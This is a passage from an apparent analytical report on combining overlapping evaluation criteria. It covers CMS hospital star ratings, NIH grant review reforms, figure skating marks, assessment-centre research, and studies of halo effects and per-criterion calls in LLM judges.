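If the measures in a group all reflect one quality, rather than being parts of a whole, it makes sense to give more weight to those that reflect it best. The mortality measures came close to reflecting one quality. In YNHHSC/CORE's factor analysis, their first dimension captured more than nine times as much variation as their second, well above the guideline of three. Their loadings ranged from 0.3 to 0.75 and never changed by more than 0.05 between ratings. The ratio for safety was only 2.3. The model was therefore a reasonable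 choice for mortality but a poor one for safety, where avoiding a fall and avoiding an infection are separate achievements.

The model also spared CMS from choosing dozens of weights and revising them whenever a measure was added or removed. YNHHSC/CORE illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary hospitals that have the same three scores, but on different mortality measures. With equal weights both get 0.33, but with weights of 45, 35 and 20 percent one gets 0.15 and the other 0.61. Experts would have to agree on such weights for every group of measures. Adelman's reply, quoted in Chicago Booth's article, compares the model to a teacher who announces how much each test counts only after seeing everyone's results.

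Missing data were another reason for using the model. A hospital that reports little gets a score close to average unless there is good evidence that it is better or worse. This caution is sensible when the evidence is weak, but the model could give little weight to a measure just because it was unrelated to PSI-90. Many small rural hospitals reported only *C. difficile* infections for safety, a measure with a loading of 0.01 in December 2017. One of these hospitals with an average number of patients and a result three standard deviations worse than the mean would have got a safety score of about −0.03.

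Adelman's alternative lets the weights differ between hospitals, within limits, and gives more weight to measures that affect more patients. Under stated conditions, it guarantees that a hospital's score won't fall if the hospital improves on every measure. When he applied it to 3,692 hospitals, 71 percent stayed in the same fifth of the ranking and only 66 hospitals moved by two fifths or more.

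### Simple averages from 2021

CMS (2020) announced that it would replace the model with a simple average of the measures in each group. It also merged the three small groups into one called timely and effective care. According to *Star Ratings Use Standardized Weighting of Measures* (2021), the merged group has 12 percent of the weight and the other four still have 22 percent each.

According to slides from the Quality Reporting Center (2021), merging the groups allowed 180 more hospitals to qualify for a rating, 157 of them small rural ones. CMS also began comparing hospitals only with others that report the same number of groups. Because of these two changes, comparing stars from before and after 2021 can't isolate the effect of averaging.

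Averaging ended the sudden shifts in weight. If a hospital reports the same measures each year, new correlations in the national data can't move its safety weight from PSI-90 to knee surgery. A simple average would also give accuracy some influence again on the essay form.

CMS added another useful step by rescaling the group scores to equal spread, so overlap within a group can't give that group extra spread. Without rescaling, a group of overlapping measures would have more influence than its stated weight suggests. The average of eight uncorrelated standardized measures has a standard deviation of 0.35, but if the eight correlate at 0.5 with one another, it is 0.75.

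Measures within the same group can still overlap. In December 2017, the readmission measures included a hospital-wide rate and separate rates for particular conditions, such as chronic lung disease. A lung patient who returns to hospital can therefore count under both. The old model put nearly all the readmission weight on the hospital-wide rate, which kept this double counting small. Weighting the same measures equally would increase it.

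Under equal weighting, a topic's share of the weight also depends on how many measures the designers divide it into. With the eight safety measures from 2018, the six infection rates together get 75 percent of the group's weight, while the ten indicators inside PSI-90 share 12.5 percent. Splitting PSI-90 into its parts would change these shares, even if hospitals' performance stayed the same.

Groups can also overlap with each other, since an infection after surgery may send a patient back to hospital. Counting both may be right, for the same reason that the town with old sewers should count both floods and contamination. But missing groups can change the balance more than overlap does. The American Hospital Association (2022) objected that when a hospital doesn't report a group, CMS transfers that group's weight to the groups the hospital does report. For a hospital without safety and patient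 experience scores, the weight of mortality rises from 22 percent to 39 percent.

The 2026 ratings are the first to put extra emphasis on safety (Quality Reporting Center, 2026). A hospital in the bottom quarter for safety can now get at most four stars if it reports at least three safety measures. Medisolv (2026), a company that sells quality-reporting software, says the cap affected 15 hospitals, while 385 got five stars. In 2027, the cap will become a one-star deduction for any hospital in the bottom quarter. Poor safety will then lower a hospital's rating twice, through the average and through the deduction, but this time CMS has chosen the double counting and published the rule.

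## NIH grant review and the question of how many criteria

Scientists who review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, score each application on several criteria and then give it a separate overall score. NIH has no formula for combining the criteria, so each reviewer decides how much weight to give them. Because reviewers don't state these weights, researchers have had to estimate them from the scores. In 2025 NIH cut the number of criteria that get a numerical score from five to two, which raises the question of how many criteria an evaluation needs.

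### Five criteria and an overall score

From 2009, reviewers scored each application from 1 (best) to 9 on five criteria: significance (how much the goals matter), innovation, approach (the methods), investigators, and environment (the institution and its facilities). Usually three reviewers read an application closely and gave these scores and a preliminary overall score. A panel then discussed roughly the better-scoring half of the applications, and every eligible member gave a final overall score.

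Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, studied 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013, of which panels had discussed 71,651. They compared the panel's final score with the reviewers' average score on each criterion. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *NIH peer review*, studied individual reviewers' preliminary scores from 2014 to 2016, in 7,471 reviews of 2,566 applications. Both studies used regression, which estimates how much the overall score changes when one criterion score changes by a point and the others stay the same. The table puts all estimates on the 1-to-9 scale.

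| Criterion | Correlation with overall score, 2010–13 | Change in overall score per point, 2010–13 | Change in overall score per point, 2014–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Significance | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Innovation | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Investigators | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Environment | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The environment score correlates moderately with the overall score but has almost no effect on it once the other criteria are held constant. Its correlation with the investigators score is 0.75, the highest for any pair of criteria, so most of what it predicts is already in the other scores. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* describes a similar pattern in grants for early-career scientists. The strongest correlation between criteria there was 0.63, between mentor and environment, perhaps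 because strong mentors tend to work at strong institutions.

Approach alone accounts for about 71 percent of the variance in the overall score (0.84 squared). Eblen and colleagues' model with all five criteria accounts for 75 percent. The other four scores therefore add little to predictions of the overall score, but the qualities they measure could still be important, because the panel could be giving approach too much weight. Reviewers may also decide on an overall score first and choose criterion scores to fit. Erosheva and colleagues found that only 43 percent of reviewers who changed their overall score after the discussion changed their criterion scores to match.

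Eblen and colleagues used the variance inflation factor to check whether the overlap made their estimates unreliable. The factor rises as the other criteria better predict the one in question. No criterion's factor exceeded 2.2, which is below the common warning threshold of 4. But even at 2.2, the other criteria predict 55 percent of a criterion's variance. With this many applications, a regression can estimate separate effects for criteria that overlap substantially.

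Erosheva and colleagues, who were mainly interested in racial disparities, found that Black applicants' preliminary overall scores were 0.35 points worse than white applicants' after adjustment for career stage, field and many other characteristics. The gap fell to 0.01 when the model also included the criterion scores, because Black applicants received worse scores on all five criteria. The data can't separate the effect of bias from that of other differences, such as research topics. But scoring criteria separately offers little protection against an influence that affects all of them.

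### From five criteria to three factors

Federal regulations require reviewers to consider all five criteria, but NIH decides how to score them. For applications due from 25 January 2025, it grouped them into three factors, which NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* describes:

| Factor | Criteria it covers | How reviewers score it |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the research | Significance, innovation | 1 to 9 |
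| Rigor and feasibility | Approach | 1 to 9 |
| Expertise and resources | Investigators, environment | Sufficient or not, with an explanation if not |

Reviewers still give a separate overall score, and all three factors can affect it.

Overlap was a minor reason for the change. NIH's *Recommendations for Simplifying R01 Review Criteria* (2021) argues mainly that the number and complexity of the criteria burdened reviewers and distracted them from the science. It also says that reviewers disagreed about what innovation meant and paid too much attention to small technical flaws, which made panels averse to risk.

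The groups worried about double counting when they discussed innovation. NIH's *Interim Report on Recommendations to Simplify Review Criteria* (2020) had placed innovation under both importance and feasibility, since a new idea can make a project more valuable and a new technique can make it more feasible. The groups later rejected this plan, partly because listing innovation twice might give it too much weight. They instead put innovation under feasibility and mentioned valuable advances in the definition of significance. The final framework moved innovation to importance. The groups also noted that much of the extra wording for clinical trials duplicated the standard criteria.

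NIH also wanted to address the halo effect, which can cause scores on different criteria to correlate. NIH's *Request for Information on Proposed Simplified Review Framework* (2022) explains that a scientist's or institution's reputation can bias judgements of the research itself. The 2021 plan would still have given expertise and resources a numerical score. Under the final framework, a famous laboratory gets the same rating as any other laboratory that can do the work. Turning a criterion into a minimum requirement helps limit double counting, though a reviewer impressed by the laboratory can still raise the other scores.

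The new groups fit the old correlations well. Investigators and environment had correlated at 0.75, and significance and innovation at 0.72. Significance had also correlated at 0.72 with approach, but NIH kept those two apart because significance concerns whether the research should be done, and approach concerns whether it can be done well. Correlation alone would have given no reason to group significance with innovation but not with approach.

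The two scored factors still overlap somewhat. When a study's feasibility is uncertain, NIH asks reviewers to consider whether "the potential for major advances" balances the uncertainty. A promising but difficult project can therefore get credit for its promise under both factors.

### The first results

Reviews under the new framework began in summer 2025, according to NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* (2026). Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, gives a regression from the first round, based on 31,432 observations. A one-point change in importance went with a change of 0.47 in the overall score, compared with 0.54 for rigor and feasibility. The figure for expertise and resources was 0.11, but reviewers don't score that factor from 1 to 9, so it isn't comparable. (One sentence in Reed's slides swaps the names of the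 first two factors, but the definitions elsewhere in the slides are clear.)

Importance probably does carry more weight now, as Reed concludes, but the increase is smaller than it looks. Significance had a coefficient of 0.26 in 2014–16, and the new factor, which also includes innovation, has 0.47. Innovation had a coefficient of 0.13, so it is fairer to compare 0.47 with the sum of the two old coefficients, 0.39. The effect of importance rose from 65 percent of the effect of approach to 87 percent.

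The reform can't fully explain that either, because NIH changed its instructions at the same time. The importance score now limits how good the overall score can be, and NIH's *Reviewer Guide* calls importance "the primary driver of overall impact". Telling reviewers this might have had the same effect with five criteria. Reed gives no correlation between the new factors, so it isn't clear whether reviewers now separate the criteria better, and the regression can't show whether they choose better research.

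Later rounds will be hard to compare with the first. After a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, panels temporarily discussed about a third of applications instead of half. NIH has also told its institutes to stop relying on score cut-offs when they decide what to fund, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), so small differences in the overall score should now matter less.

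### Figure skating makes a similar cut

The International Skating Union made a similar change in 2022. Besides technical points for jumps and spins, judges had given each program five marks out of ten, for skating skills, transitions, performance, composition and interpretation of the music. The union cut these to three marks, for composition, presentation and skating skills. Composition absorbed transitions, the links between elements, and presentation combined performance with interpretation.

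A skater's five marks were usually close, often within a point of one another. Suppose skaters' general levels have a standard deviation of one point, and each mark differs from the skater's level by an independent amount with a standard deviation of a quarter of a point. Any two marks then correlate at 0.94. Some marks were hard to explain by general ability, although good skaters may well be good at everything. Before the 2010 Olympics, the Russian champion Evgeni Plushenko said that he and a French rival had no transitions because they concentrated on their jumps, yet judges had given both men respectable marks for transitions.

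The union raised the multipliers so that the three marks together were worth as much as the five had been. In the men's free skate, the multiplier for each mark went from 2 to 3.33, which kept the maximum at about 100 points. Skating skills rose from 20 of those points to 33, just as accuracy gained weight when the teacher merged clarity and readability. Reducing the number of criteria changes the weights of those that remain, even if the designer only wanted to simplify the form.

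### How many dimensions can assessors separate?

Some of the best evidence on the number of criteria comes from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch job candidates in exercises such as mock meetings and rate them on dimensions such as leadership and planning. In an experiment by Gaugler and Thornton (1989), assessors used three, six or nine dimensions. Those with only a few were better at matching behaviour to the right dimension and rated candidates more accurately than those with many.

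A likely explanation is that observers have limited attention. Part of the advantage in matching could also come from chance, since a random guess is right one time in three with three dimensions but only one time in nine with nine. The experiment compared how accurately people rated the dimensions they had, but it did not test whether three dimensions cover everything an employer needs to know.

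Later studies also suggest that long lists contain few separate dimensions. Arthur and colleagues (2003) sorted 168 dimension labels from earlier research into six broad groups. Ratings on four of the six explained about 20 percent of the variance in job performance, and adding the other two did not improve the prediction. Bowler and Woehr (2006) combined data from many assessment centres and attributed 22 percent of the variance in ratings to the dimensions and 34 percent to the exercises. A candidate's planning score in a mock meeting may therefore resemble the leadership score from the same meeting more than the planning score from a written exercise.

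If so, adding an exercise may provide more new information than adding a dimension. ACER's proposal to have Australian pupils write three short pieces instead of one relies on the same idea. None of this research establishes a maximum number of criteria for every task, but it gives little support to asking one person for nine separate judgements of one performance.

### The diminishing return from extra criteria

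Even an assessor with unlimited attention would gain less and less from adding criteria that overlap. Suppose each of k criteria has a variance of one and correlates at v with the quality the evaluation is meant to measure, and any two criteria correlate at r. If the target also has a variance of one, the sum of the scores has a covariance of kv with it. The variance of the sum is k, from the criteria themselves, plus k(k − 1)r, from the covariances between them. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives:

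correlation of the sum with the target = kv ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)r)

The table uses this formula for criteria that each correlate at 0.6 with the target.

| Number of criteria | r = 0.36 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Ceiling | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

When the criteria correlate at 0.5, the second one adds 0.09 to the correlation, while the sixth to tenth together add less than 0.04. However many criteria are added, the correlation can't exceed v ÷ √r, which is 0.85 in this case. Two uncorrelated criteria would be enough to reach that value. When the criteria correlate at 0.9, even the second adds little.

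The column for 0.36 shows when extra overlapping criteria still help. If each score consists of the target quality plus its own independent error, two criteria correlate at v times v, which is 0.36 here. They overlap only because they measure the same target, so adding more criteria averages out the errors and the ceiling is 1. A correlation above 0.36 means that the criteria also share something else that averaging more of them can't remove, such as the rater's general impression, the length of the answer or some irrelevant skill.

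A second reviewer is therefore often more useful than another criterion. As in the school writing test, one person's mistake can affect every criterion score while the usual measures of reliability stay high, but a second reviewer may not make the same mistake. Extra criteria for the same reviewer are most useful when they require looking at different evidence, for example when one covers the sample size and another covers the control group.

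The formula assumes that all criteria are equally good and equally correlated. People tend to list the most important criteria first, so the real return from each new criterion may fall faster than the formula implies. The formula also applies to predicting a single target, not to adding up separate benefits, which the town with old sewers had to do.

### Do the weights matter?

Two well-known papers suggest that calculating better weights to correct for overlap often gains little. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, argued that equal weights usually predict nearly as well as the best possible weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gave examples in which equal weights predicted better than weights estimated by regression. One example used three measures to predict how university staff would later rate graduate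 students. The equally weighted sum correlated at 0.48 with the ratings, but the correlation was only 0.38 when regression weights were applied to new students. Weights estimated from a small sample partly fit chance patterns in that sample, which makes them less accurate for new cases.

Overlap strengthens this argument, because similar criteria can replace one another. Suppose one person weights five criteria equally and another weights them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The two sets of totals correlate at 0.90 if the criteria are uncorrelated, at 0.98 if every pair of criteria correlates at 0.5, and at 0.998 if every pair correlates at 0.9.

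The argument holds only if the criteria all point in the right direction and are roughly similar in value. NIH's old criteria were not similar in value, at least as predictors of the panel's verdict. In Eblen and colleagues' data, Approach alone correlated at 0.84 with the overall score. Their correlations imply that adding the other four criteria, all weaker predictors, with equal weight (after giving each criterion the same spread) would lower the correlation to about 0.73.

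Totals that correlate highly can also rank particular cases differently. Weighting clarity, readability and accuracy at 26, 26 and 49 percent gives totals that correlate at 0.96 with equally weighted ones, but reverses the order of Essays X and Y. Such a reversal matters a lot to an applicant just below a funding cut-off, though little in a study of thousands of students.

Dawes also assumed that someone who knew the subject had chosen the variables. Equal weighting doesn't determine how many criteria should measure the same quality, so the case for it is strongest after someone has removed the duplicates.

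### Rubric size for AI judges

Rubrics for AI systems are often longer than the ones people use. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, doctors wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten each. PRBench, a test of legal and financial work from the same year, has 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks, or nearly 18 each. Language models also write long rubrics. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that most examples in the generated data it examined had at least seven criteria.

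An AI judge doesn't get tired, so a long list of criteria might reduce its accuracy less than a person's. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) provides some evidence for this from judges that compare pairs of images. For pairs that people have already compared, a model writes criteria to explain each choice, checks whether the criteria reproduce it, and rewrites or discards those that don't. It then organises the rest into one rubric. The judge's agreement with human preferences rose from 69.8 percent with one criterion to 74.4 percent with 20.

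The gain is real but modest for a list 20 times as long. Comparing it with the formula requires a rough conversion from accuracy to correlation. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and correlate at ρ, they put a pair in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ π, so the two accuracies correspond to correlations with human preference of about 0.58 and 0.69. By the formula, 20 criteria would produce that improvement if they correlated at about 0.69 with each other, and the first five would produce about four-fifths of it. This is only an illustration, because the judge reads the rubric and picks an image instead of adding up scores. A judge with one written criterion can also apply unwritten standards.

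Liu and colleagues tested the opposite change. They randomly removed a few criteria from each training example for a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then retrained the model. Accuracy was 95.65 percent with the full rubrics and between 95.23 and 95.70 percent after the deletions. Their text describes removing one to three criteria, but their table labels the results from zero to two. They concluded that many of the criteria were redundant.

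The experiment is weak evidence for their claim, though they may be right. With seven criteria that each correlate at 0.6 with the target and 0.5 with each other, the formula gives a correlation of 0.794, compared with 0.786 for six. Removing one of seven criteria therefore makes little difference even when every criterion contributes equally. The model was also close to perfect accuracy, which leaves little room to see a difference, and it could have learned the missing criteria from the examples. Removing irrelevant criteria would also produce the same result as removing redundant ones. A stronger test would cut the list to one or two criteria and compare random deletions with deletions of suspected duplicates.

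The two experiments are compatible, because one compares a single criterion with 20 and the other removes a few from a list that is already fairly long. Both fit a curve that rises quickly and then flattens as criteria are added. The point where it flattens depends on how much the criteria overlap and how reliably the judge can apply them, so neither experiment supports a standard number of criteria.

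In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) recommend the fewest criteria that can distinguish good answers from bad, cover the important requirements and remain useful as models improve. Each extra criterion adds to the computing time and the time people spend checking, and gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Their method for generating rubrics first adds missing criteria and then removes misleading ones, such as those that weaker models meet more often than stronger models. Another method keeps splitting broad criteria into narrower ones until it has rejected a set number of new proposals.

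Some criteria that add nothing now, such as one that penalises an error found in every answer, are worth keeping so that the evaluation stays useful as models improve.

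## Language models as judges: do they keep criteria apart?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores pieces of work or picks the better of two. Given a long rubric, it could blur the criteria together, as the markers of the Australian writing tests did. Researchers have found mixed evidence of this. On one popular benchmark, judges' scores on most criteria were nearly interchangeable, but on essays and news summaries, judges seemed to separate criteria about as well as trained people.

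### Five scores and a verdict

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark for comparing language models. It uses 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. An LLM judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and rates it on a five-level scale, from much worse to much better. The benchmark is meant to predict how Arena users would vote.

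In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges score two answers against each other on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In the same reply, the judge then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict. The instructions included a warning not to mix criteria. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all old or small by the standards of late 2026.

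The rank correlation between criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because the hint that short answers typically score higher appears under both correctness and conciseness. Correctness also covers following instructions about style and formatting.

The choice of models probably matters more. They ranged from a version of GPT-4 down to OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers tend to be wrong, incomplete and badly written all at once. Large differences in general level are enough to produce correlations this high, as with the figure skaters. If the skaters' levels had varied by only a quarter of a point instead of a full point, their marks would have correlated at 0.5 instead of 0.94. Feuer and colleagues don't make clear whether they correlated scores for single answers or averages for each model. Averages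 would push the correlations higher, because differences between criteria on particular answers would partly cancel out.

### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

They also tested how well the five scores predict the judge's own verdict, using a regression:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

The computer chooses the b values that make the squared errors as small as possible. The share of variance explained is then:

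R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their mean)

A second version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, so that style, for example, can count for more when an answer is correct. The last column of the table is based on this version. The ranges cover two sets of models.

| Judge | R² from the five scores | R² with squares and products | Left unexplained |
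|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

Some of DeepSeek's unexplained variance may come from unreadable replies. When DeepSeek judged without reasoning, the researchers' program failed to extract about 13 percent of its scores for one set of models and 17 percent for the other, and counted these as ties. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because QwQ's share of unexplained variance was about the same on both sets, even though its failure rate was 5 percent on one and 1 percent on the other.

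Another possible cause is that the judges weighted the criteria differently for each question, as instructed, while the regression uses the same weights throughout. But this explanation conflicts with the high correlations, because reweighting highly correlated criteria barely changes the totals. Either the criteria correlate less on single answers than the headline figure suggests, or the verdicts depart from the scores.

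GPT-4o-mini's result is less alarming when compared with human reviews. In the NIH data, the five criterion scores explained 75 percent of the variance in panels' overall scores, and few people would call those overall scores noise. However, the NIH scores were averaged over several reviewers, which makes them easier to predict. DeepSeek's figures are much harder to defend.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the five scores explained 99.8 percent of the variance, and the more flexible equation explained all of it. They conclude that the conversion hides uncertainty. Part of this close fit is automatic, because a ranking has one score per model and the set that GPT-4o-mini judged contains only 12 models. An equation with 20 terms can fit any 12 points perfectly.

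High correlations between criteria and a low R² are different faults. A judge might give an answer 4 on all five criteria and a verdict of 4. The verdict follows from the scores, but the scores all record one impression, so adding them up would count it five times. Another judge might give 5, 2, 4, 1 and 3, and then choose its verdict by the length of the answer. Those scores are useful, so an evaluator could ignore the verdict and calculate a weighted sum of the scores instead. Doing the same with the first judge would make its double counting worse. Arena-Hard Auto ranks models by the verdict alone, so overlap between the five scores doesn't count anything twice in its ranking.

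A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), treats the gap between a judge's scores and its verdict as a bias, and limits its effect by shrinking the scores towards a central value and adding random noise. This makes the scores reflect their uncertainty better but doesn't make the verdict follow the rubric.

### Residual halo in essay marking

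*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preregistered study, found less overlap in essay marking. Twelve models from four providers each marked 977 Brazilian essays three times, scoring all five competencies in a single reply, with up to 200 points for each.

Raw correlations between the five scores mix a judge's habits with real differences between essays. Sunkavalli therefore used a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Leaving out a small term for repeated runs, it is:

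log(chance of level k ÷ chance of level k − 1) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold for level k

A residual is the actual score minus the score this model predicts. Suppose a judge gives an essay 160 for grammar when the model predicts 120. If the judge's scores for argument and vocabulary on that essay also tend to be higher than predicted, something other than overall quality and severity links them. Residual halo is the average correlation between residuals on different competencies. It should be close to zero if the scores are locally independent, meaning unrelated once overall quality is held fixed.

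Residual halo averaged 0.264 across the 12 judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, so the model accounted for a large part of them but not all.

To judge whether 0.264 is high, Sunkavalli first compared it with the residual halo of trained people who had marked American school essays, which averaged 0.148. The difference just exceeded the preregistered margin of 0.10. But the people and the judges had marked different essays, in different languages, on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges mark two sets of the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to everyone's scores on each set:

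| Essays | Judges' residual halo | Judges' median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this matched comparison, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved because the check was not preregistered and the results depend heavily on how one fits the statistical model. When that model included only the human raters, their residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.26.

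That jump probably occurs because the model estimates an essay's quality from everyone's scores, and 11 judges outnumber two people. Residual halo measures how far one rater's general impression differs from that consensus. If a human rater likes an essay more than the judges do, that rater's scores will be higher than predicted on every trait, which looks like halo. But any halo that all the judges share becomes part of the essay's estimated quality and largely disappears from their residuals. The matched comparison is fairer than the original one in its choice of essays and traits, but it probably understates the judges' halo.

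### Four criteria for news summaries

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares language models as judges with experts and untrained crowd workers. Two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. Three experts and five crowd workers had already scored the same summaries.

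For each pair of criteria, the researchers treated the two sets of scores as if they came from two raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

| Scores from | Average alpha over the six pairs | Average ignoring minus signs |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 |
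| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 |

By this measure, the judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did and much more sharply than the crowd, but they grouped them differently. The experts' scores for coherence agreed with those for relevance (0.52), and their scores for consistency agreed with those for fluency (0.43). Gemma's strongest agreement was between coherence and fluency (0.53), while its scores for consistency and fluency disagreed (−0.42). Qwen's scores for consistency did not agree with its scores for the other three criteria, which were weakly related to one another.

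Alpha is a poor measure of overlap, however, because it also depends on how high the scores are. Suppose three summaries score 1, 2 and 3 for coherence and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency. The two criteria correlate perfectly, and adding them would count the same differences twice, yet alpha is about −0.05.

How high the scores were on each criterion could explain much of the grouping. The experts gave a 4 or 5 to about 90 percent of summaries for consistency and fluency, but to about half for coherence and 70 percent for relevance. Gemma gave high scores for consistency and low ones for fluency, possibly because its fluency rubric penalised capitalisation errors and all the summaries were in lower case. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, which would raise their agreement. The results show that the two judges didn't give every criterion the same score, but are weaker evidence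 that the scores vary independently.

Haldar and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They broke it down into thousands of features and identified those that were active more often on summaries the experts had rated either high or low. When they did this separately on two halves of the data, the lists of features for the same criterion overlapped by 0.86 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen. The lists for different criteria overlapped by only 0.62 and 0.40. This suggests that the judges process the criteria differently, but the lists also depended on the experts' ratings. Different ratings could produce different lists even if a judge's internal activity were identical for every criterion.

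### Why the results differ

The headline figures are not measurements of the same thing.

| | Arena-Hard Auto | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work judged | Pairs of chatbot answers | Single essays | Single summaries |
| Criteria per call | Five, plus a verdict | Five | One |
| Measure of overlap | Raw rank correlation | Correlation of residuals | Agreement (alpha) |
| Result | Above 0.93 for most pairs | 0.264 on average | 0.10 and 0.06 on average |

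Removing differences in quality and severity explains part of the gap between the first two. But the essay judges' raw correlations were also well below 0.93, so there must be other causes. One is how widely the work varies in quality. When answers range from GPT-4's to OPT-125m's, any competent judge's scores on different criteria will correlate more strongly.

Residual halo also varies with the judge model. In the essay audit, all 12 judges marked the same essays with the same prompt, and the highest residual halo was about three times the lowest. Newer models were not reliably better. Residual halo fell from 0.38 in Llama 3.3 to 0.16 in Llama 4, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite.

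It is less clear how much the prompt's wording contributes. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, kept the questions and answers from a newer version of Arena-Hard fixed and changed only the judging. Rerunning GPT-4.1 with the same instructions changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2 percent of questions. Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9 percent, which was 6.7 points more than reruns alone would explain. A prompt that asked for the verdict without reasoning, and dropped some other instructions, changed 41.6 percent. Wording therefore affects verdicts, and some of the unexplained variance in the Arena-Hard Auto regression could be randomness like that seen in the reruns. But Yorke's judge gave no separate criterion scores, so the experiment can't show whether wording affects overlap.

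The hardest explanation to rule out is that the scores correlate because the qualities themselves correlate in the texts. None of these studies changed one quality of a text while keeping the others fixed. If an evaluator inserted factual errors into an otherwise unchanged essay and the judge's style score fell, that would be strong evidence of a halo effect.

### Judging one criterion per call

One remedy is to ask the judge about each criterion in a separate call, so that its earlier scores can't influence later ones. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheap judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease.

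The result is encouraging but exploratory. Each separate call still includes the whole essay, so a general impression can affect every score. This may also have happened in the Western Australian experiment, where each human rater marked a single criterion. Separate calls also give each score its own random variation, which lowers correlations even if the judge is no better at telling the criteria apart.

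Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same, so the researchers concluded that asking for all the scores at once hadn't caused the problems they found. A stable ranking is weak support for this, because almost any method would put GPT-4 above OPT-125m.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the largest comparison of judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole rubric in a single call. It used nine sets of work that people had already scored, including chemistry answers, medical conversations and learners' essays. Three inexpensive judges made 5,003 criterion judgements on 1,021 pieces of work using each method. Accuracy is the percentage of judgements that matched the human score.

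| Judge | Cost, whole rubric | Cost, one criterion per call | Accuracy gain from separate calls | Gain without the learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.01 | $1.84 | −1.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $11.52 | $20.59 | −1.4 points | +0.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $3.40 | $4.18 | −0.3 points | −1.2 points |

Separate calls did not generally improve accuracy. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only four showed a clear difference, two in each direction. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only differences that remained in the main test were on the learners' essays, where Luna and Gemini were about six points more accurate with the whole rubric. Both judges had scored these essays too harshly in separate calls and were more lenient with the whole rubric, so the gain may have little to do with how well they separated the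 criteria. Luna's accuracy on one criterion, cohesion, fell from 45 to 33 percent with the whole rubric.

Judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many calls but raised the cost by only 23 to 82 percent. The judge has to write an explanation for each criterion either way, and these explanations, together with any reasoning before them, make up most of the cost. Some providers also charge less for instructions that are repeated in every call.

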